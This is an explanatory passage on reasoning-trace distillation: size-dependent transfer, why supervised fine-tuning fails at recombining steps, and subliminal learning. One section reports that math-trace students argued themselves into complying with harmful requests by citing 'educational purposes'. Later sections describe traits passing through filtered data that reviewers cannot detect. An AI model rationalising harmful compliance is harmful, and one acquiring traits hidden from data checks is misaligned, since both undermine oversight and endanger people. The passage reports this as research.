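Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, made a similar comparison over more model sizes and tasks. They used two sets of questions, 1.3 million general and 300,000 mathematical. They had a teacher model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer every question both with and without a reasoning trace, then trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on each version.

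The table shows how many percentage points a student gained or lost when its training answers included traces. Open questions require a written answer, and the rest are multiple choice.

| Training questions | Test | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | General, open | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| General | General, multiple choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
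| General | Mathematics, open | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
| Mathematics | General, open | −23.6 | −12.5 | −11.2 | −6.1 | −1.6 |
| Mathematics | General, multiple choice | −14.9 | −8.1 | −0.5 | +6.6 | +8.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, open | −5.3 | +3.2 | +12.0 | +14.0 | +14.9 |

Training on reasoning traces for general questions helped nearly every student model. Traces for mathematics questions made small students much worse at everything else, though this damage shrank steadily as student size increased. The mathematics questions alone did not cause the damage, since students trained on the same questions without traces stayed competitive on general tasks.

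These students each went through their data only once, so they may have only reached the dip that Ren and colleagues describe. However, they saw 300,000 mathematics examples, while Ren and colleagues' students saw about 164,000 across all eight passes combined. Repetition may matter more than the total number of examples, but nobody has trained the small students for longer to find out.

Traces also required more computation because they were 5 to 20 times as long as the plain answers. For the same amount of training computation, a larger model trained without traces usually did at least as well. On open mathematics questions, a 7B student trained without traces scored 45.0% and a 1.5B student trained with them scored 43.7%, and the larger student took less computation to train. Traces were worth the extra computation mainly on open questions, for students with 7 billion weights or more.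 Even then, students got most of the benefit by training on plain answers first and using traces for only the last quarter of the data.

Whether a set of mathematics traces improves or damages a student's general ability can therefore depend on the student's size, which can't be discovered by checking the traces.

### When a student can recombine steps

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why SFT often fails when a problem requires combining familiar steps in a new way. It describes a trace as a combination of skills, such as substituting one expression into another, and routing, which means choosing which earlier result each skill uses. Under this theory, a model has to learn these pieces separately to solve a new kind of problem.

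It is difficult for the student model to learn which steps are choices if the training set shows one solution per problem. From 2(x + 3) = 14, a solver can divide by 2 to get x + 3 = 7 or expand to get 2x + 6 = 14. If every trace expands, the traces don't show whether expanding is a choice or something that always happens after brackets.

The theory makes this precise. Take all the valid traces for a problem, with the probability of each, and let s be the total probability of those that the training set can show. Averaged over problems, the difference between the full set of traces and the visible part is

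difference = 2(1 − s)

where the difference adds up the gaps in probability over all traces. It is 0 if the training set hides nothing and approaches 2 if it hides nearly everything. If dividing and expanding are equally common and the training set shows only expanding, s is 0.5 and the difference is 1. More examples of expanding would not reduce it.

RL can fill such gaps because the model tries its own variants. Suppose the model divides first in 10% of its attempts, and 60% of those succeed, compared with 20% of the others. Overall, 24% of attempts succeed (0.06 + 0.18), and the model divides first in a quarter of those. Rewarding successes therefore makes dividing first more common. This works only if the model already divides first occasionally and doing so helps.

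A further condition is that each local connection between pieces has appeared somewhere in training. The theory then guarantees that a model can solve a new combination of those pieces, even if the whole combination never appeared.

Kong and colleagues tested the theory on chains of string operations, in which each function's output becomes the next one's input. After SFT, their model solved 83% of three-step chains it had trained on but only 22% of new ones. RL raised these figures to 98% and 55%. In another test, the model scored 4.8% on unfamiliar four-step chains after SFT. Adding RL on single functions raised this to 14.8%, while adding RL on three-step chains raised it to 42.6%.

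These tasks are far simpler than mathematics, but the theory fits both sides of the dispute about memorising. A training set with one short solution per problem leaves out most of the alternatives. A long trace leaves out fewer, because it may include two or three approaches to the same problem, with how each one starts and why it fails. This might partly explain why long traces transferred so well in Ren and colleagues' experiments, though nobody has tested this. The theory also implies that a person could confirm that every step in a dataset is correct and still miss its main weakness, which is the solutions it leaves out.

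### Harmful requests after harmless mathematics

Ren and colleagues also gave their student models 300 harmful requests about topics such as weapons, hacking and financial crime. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for full compliance, counted as harmful. A separate program searched the models' reasoning for signs of justifying compliance, such as repeated appeals to education or research.

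| Qwen3-14B-Base, by training data | Harmful replies (%) | Replies with self-persuasion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Mathematics, without traces | 23.3 | 31.0 |
| Mathematics, with traces | 53.7 | 67.3 |

The last two students trained on the same questions and final solutions, so the traces must account for most of the increase. Before training, the model often refused in one sentence. The student trained on traces typically began with a warning, decided that the request could serve "educational purposes", and then complied with some caveats.

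The student trained without traces wrote better replies to everyday requests than the student trained with them, according to a reward model, but complied with harmful requests much less often. Greater general helpfulness therefore does not seem to explain why the student trained with traces complied more. Ren and colleagues suggest that long traces teach persistence. A student that has learned to look for a way around every obstacle may treat its own tendency to refuse as another obstacle.

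The measure of self-persuasion is weaker evidence for this. Across training with traces, it had a correlation of 0.98 with the share of harmful replies. But the student trained without traces showed five times as much self-persuasion as the base model and was hardly more harmful. The program also counts phrases, so longer traces can score higher because of their length. The experiment shows that traces weakened refusals, but it doesn't identify which feature of the traces did so.

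These were base models, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the figures don't show how much safety a finished chatbot would lose. Still, every trace in the training set was a correct solution to a mathematics problem, so searching the set for dangerous content would have turned up nothing to remove.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A careful reader might notice that those traces were persistent. But in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training text shows no sign of what the student picks up.

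In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about the animal. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

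*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the effect also occurs with code and chain-of-thought reasoning, mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. In the reasoning version, a teacher with some trait writes traces for an unrelated task, a filter removes any that reveal the trait, and the student acquires the trait by training on the rest. Developers make ordinary trace datasets in a similar way. The more detailed experiments use numbers, which make it clear that the meaning of the text is not what transmits the trait.

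### Why matching one output changes another

A short piece of mathematics shows how this can happen. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a version in which the teacher and student each take a single training step from the same weights. In simplified form, the argument goes as follows:

1. The teacher takes a small step towards the trait, which changes its weights by d.
2. This also changes its outputs on an unrelated prompt, by about Jd. Here J is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight.
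3. The student, still at the original weights, takes a step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If the loss is half the squared difference, the step is εJᵀJd, where ε is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged.
4. The overlap between the two steps, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, is

overlap = ε |Jd|²

which can't be negative. So the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the trait has no effect on the unrelated outputs. Since that direction strengthened the trait in the teacher, it strengthens it in the student too.

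A toy model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at zero. Its score for "cat" is w₁ + w₂ and its score for the number 7 is w₁. Training one copy, the teacher, to write "cat" more often raises both weights by 0.1, so it also writes 7 slightly more often. Training a second copy, the student, to match the teacher's score for 7 raises its w₁ by 0.1. This also raises the student's score for "cat", although its training never included the word.

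In a different model, the score for 7 might be −w₁. To copy the same teacher, that student would have to lower w₁, which would weaken its preference for cats. The argument therefore requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. If they don't, J differs between them, and the overlap can be positive, negative or zero.

The argument covers only the first training step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examined the later steps in a small network that classifies images of digits. The overlap remained weak but positive throughout training and helped to cause the transfer. It is unknown whether the same is true of a large language model trained on long traces. The argument also assumes that the student sees the teacher's full outputs, while in SFT it sees only the tokens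 the teacher sampled.

### How far the effect extends

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. In their test of a preference for wolves, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of replies before training. After training with LoRA, that share peaked at 50.4% with a medium-sized addition to the weights and fell to 10.3% with the largest. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they called it an artefact of LoRA.

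The trait also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that comes before a user's question. After training with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, the student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its replies under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. Someone checking a student with the wrong prompt could therefore miss the trait completely.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree that LoRA is necessary. They transferred preferences while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small base model. They also tested many combinations of training settings to see whether teacher and student must share a starting point. The control students learned from numbers produced by a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many of the other students were more likely to name the preferred animal than any control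 was, and the typical increase among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median increase among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

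Traits can therefore transfer between models with different starting weights, though the effect is usually weak. This contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which treats shared starting weights as a requirement. But the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so a normal distillation run might show less. The traits were also trivial, mostly favourite animals with a few trees and colours.

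Results differ on where in the data the signal lies. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its replies, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their order. Transfer to GPT-4.1 nano dropped sharply, which suggested that the signal was in the sequences. Tang and colleagues instead drew random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each one. These kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A program that counts how often each number appears might therefore detect a biased teacher in some cases, even though a person reading the lists would see only random numbers.

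*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that paraphrasing the data also destroys the signal, so having a different model reword a trace dataset may protect a student better than having people read it. Rewording is not certain to work on prose, however. Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which preferences passed between different families of models through filtered ordinary text. Reasoning traces are mostly prose, which can carry meaning that a filter misses.

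*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of misaligned behaviour, notes that plain SFT gives the student less information about the teacher than distillation methods that reveal the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. Tang and colleagues tried one of those methods, in which the student writes all the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, even though the researchers had screened the text for words related to bears.

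The number experiments suggest that a model fine-tuned on reasoning traces is most likely to pick up hidden traits when the traces come from a copy or close relative of itself. DeepSeek's six students started from Qwen and Llama models, so they were less exposed to this risk than R1, which had the same base model as the version that wrote the traces. Any model that trains on its own filtered attempts is exposed in the same way as R1.
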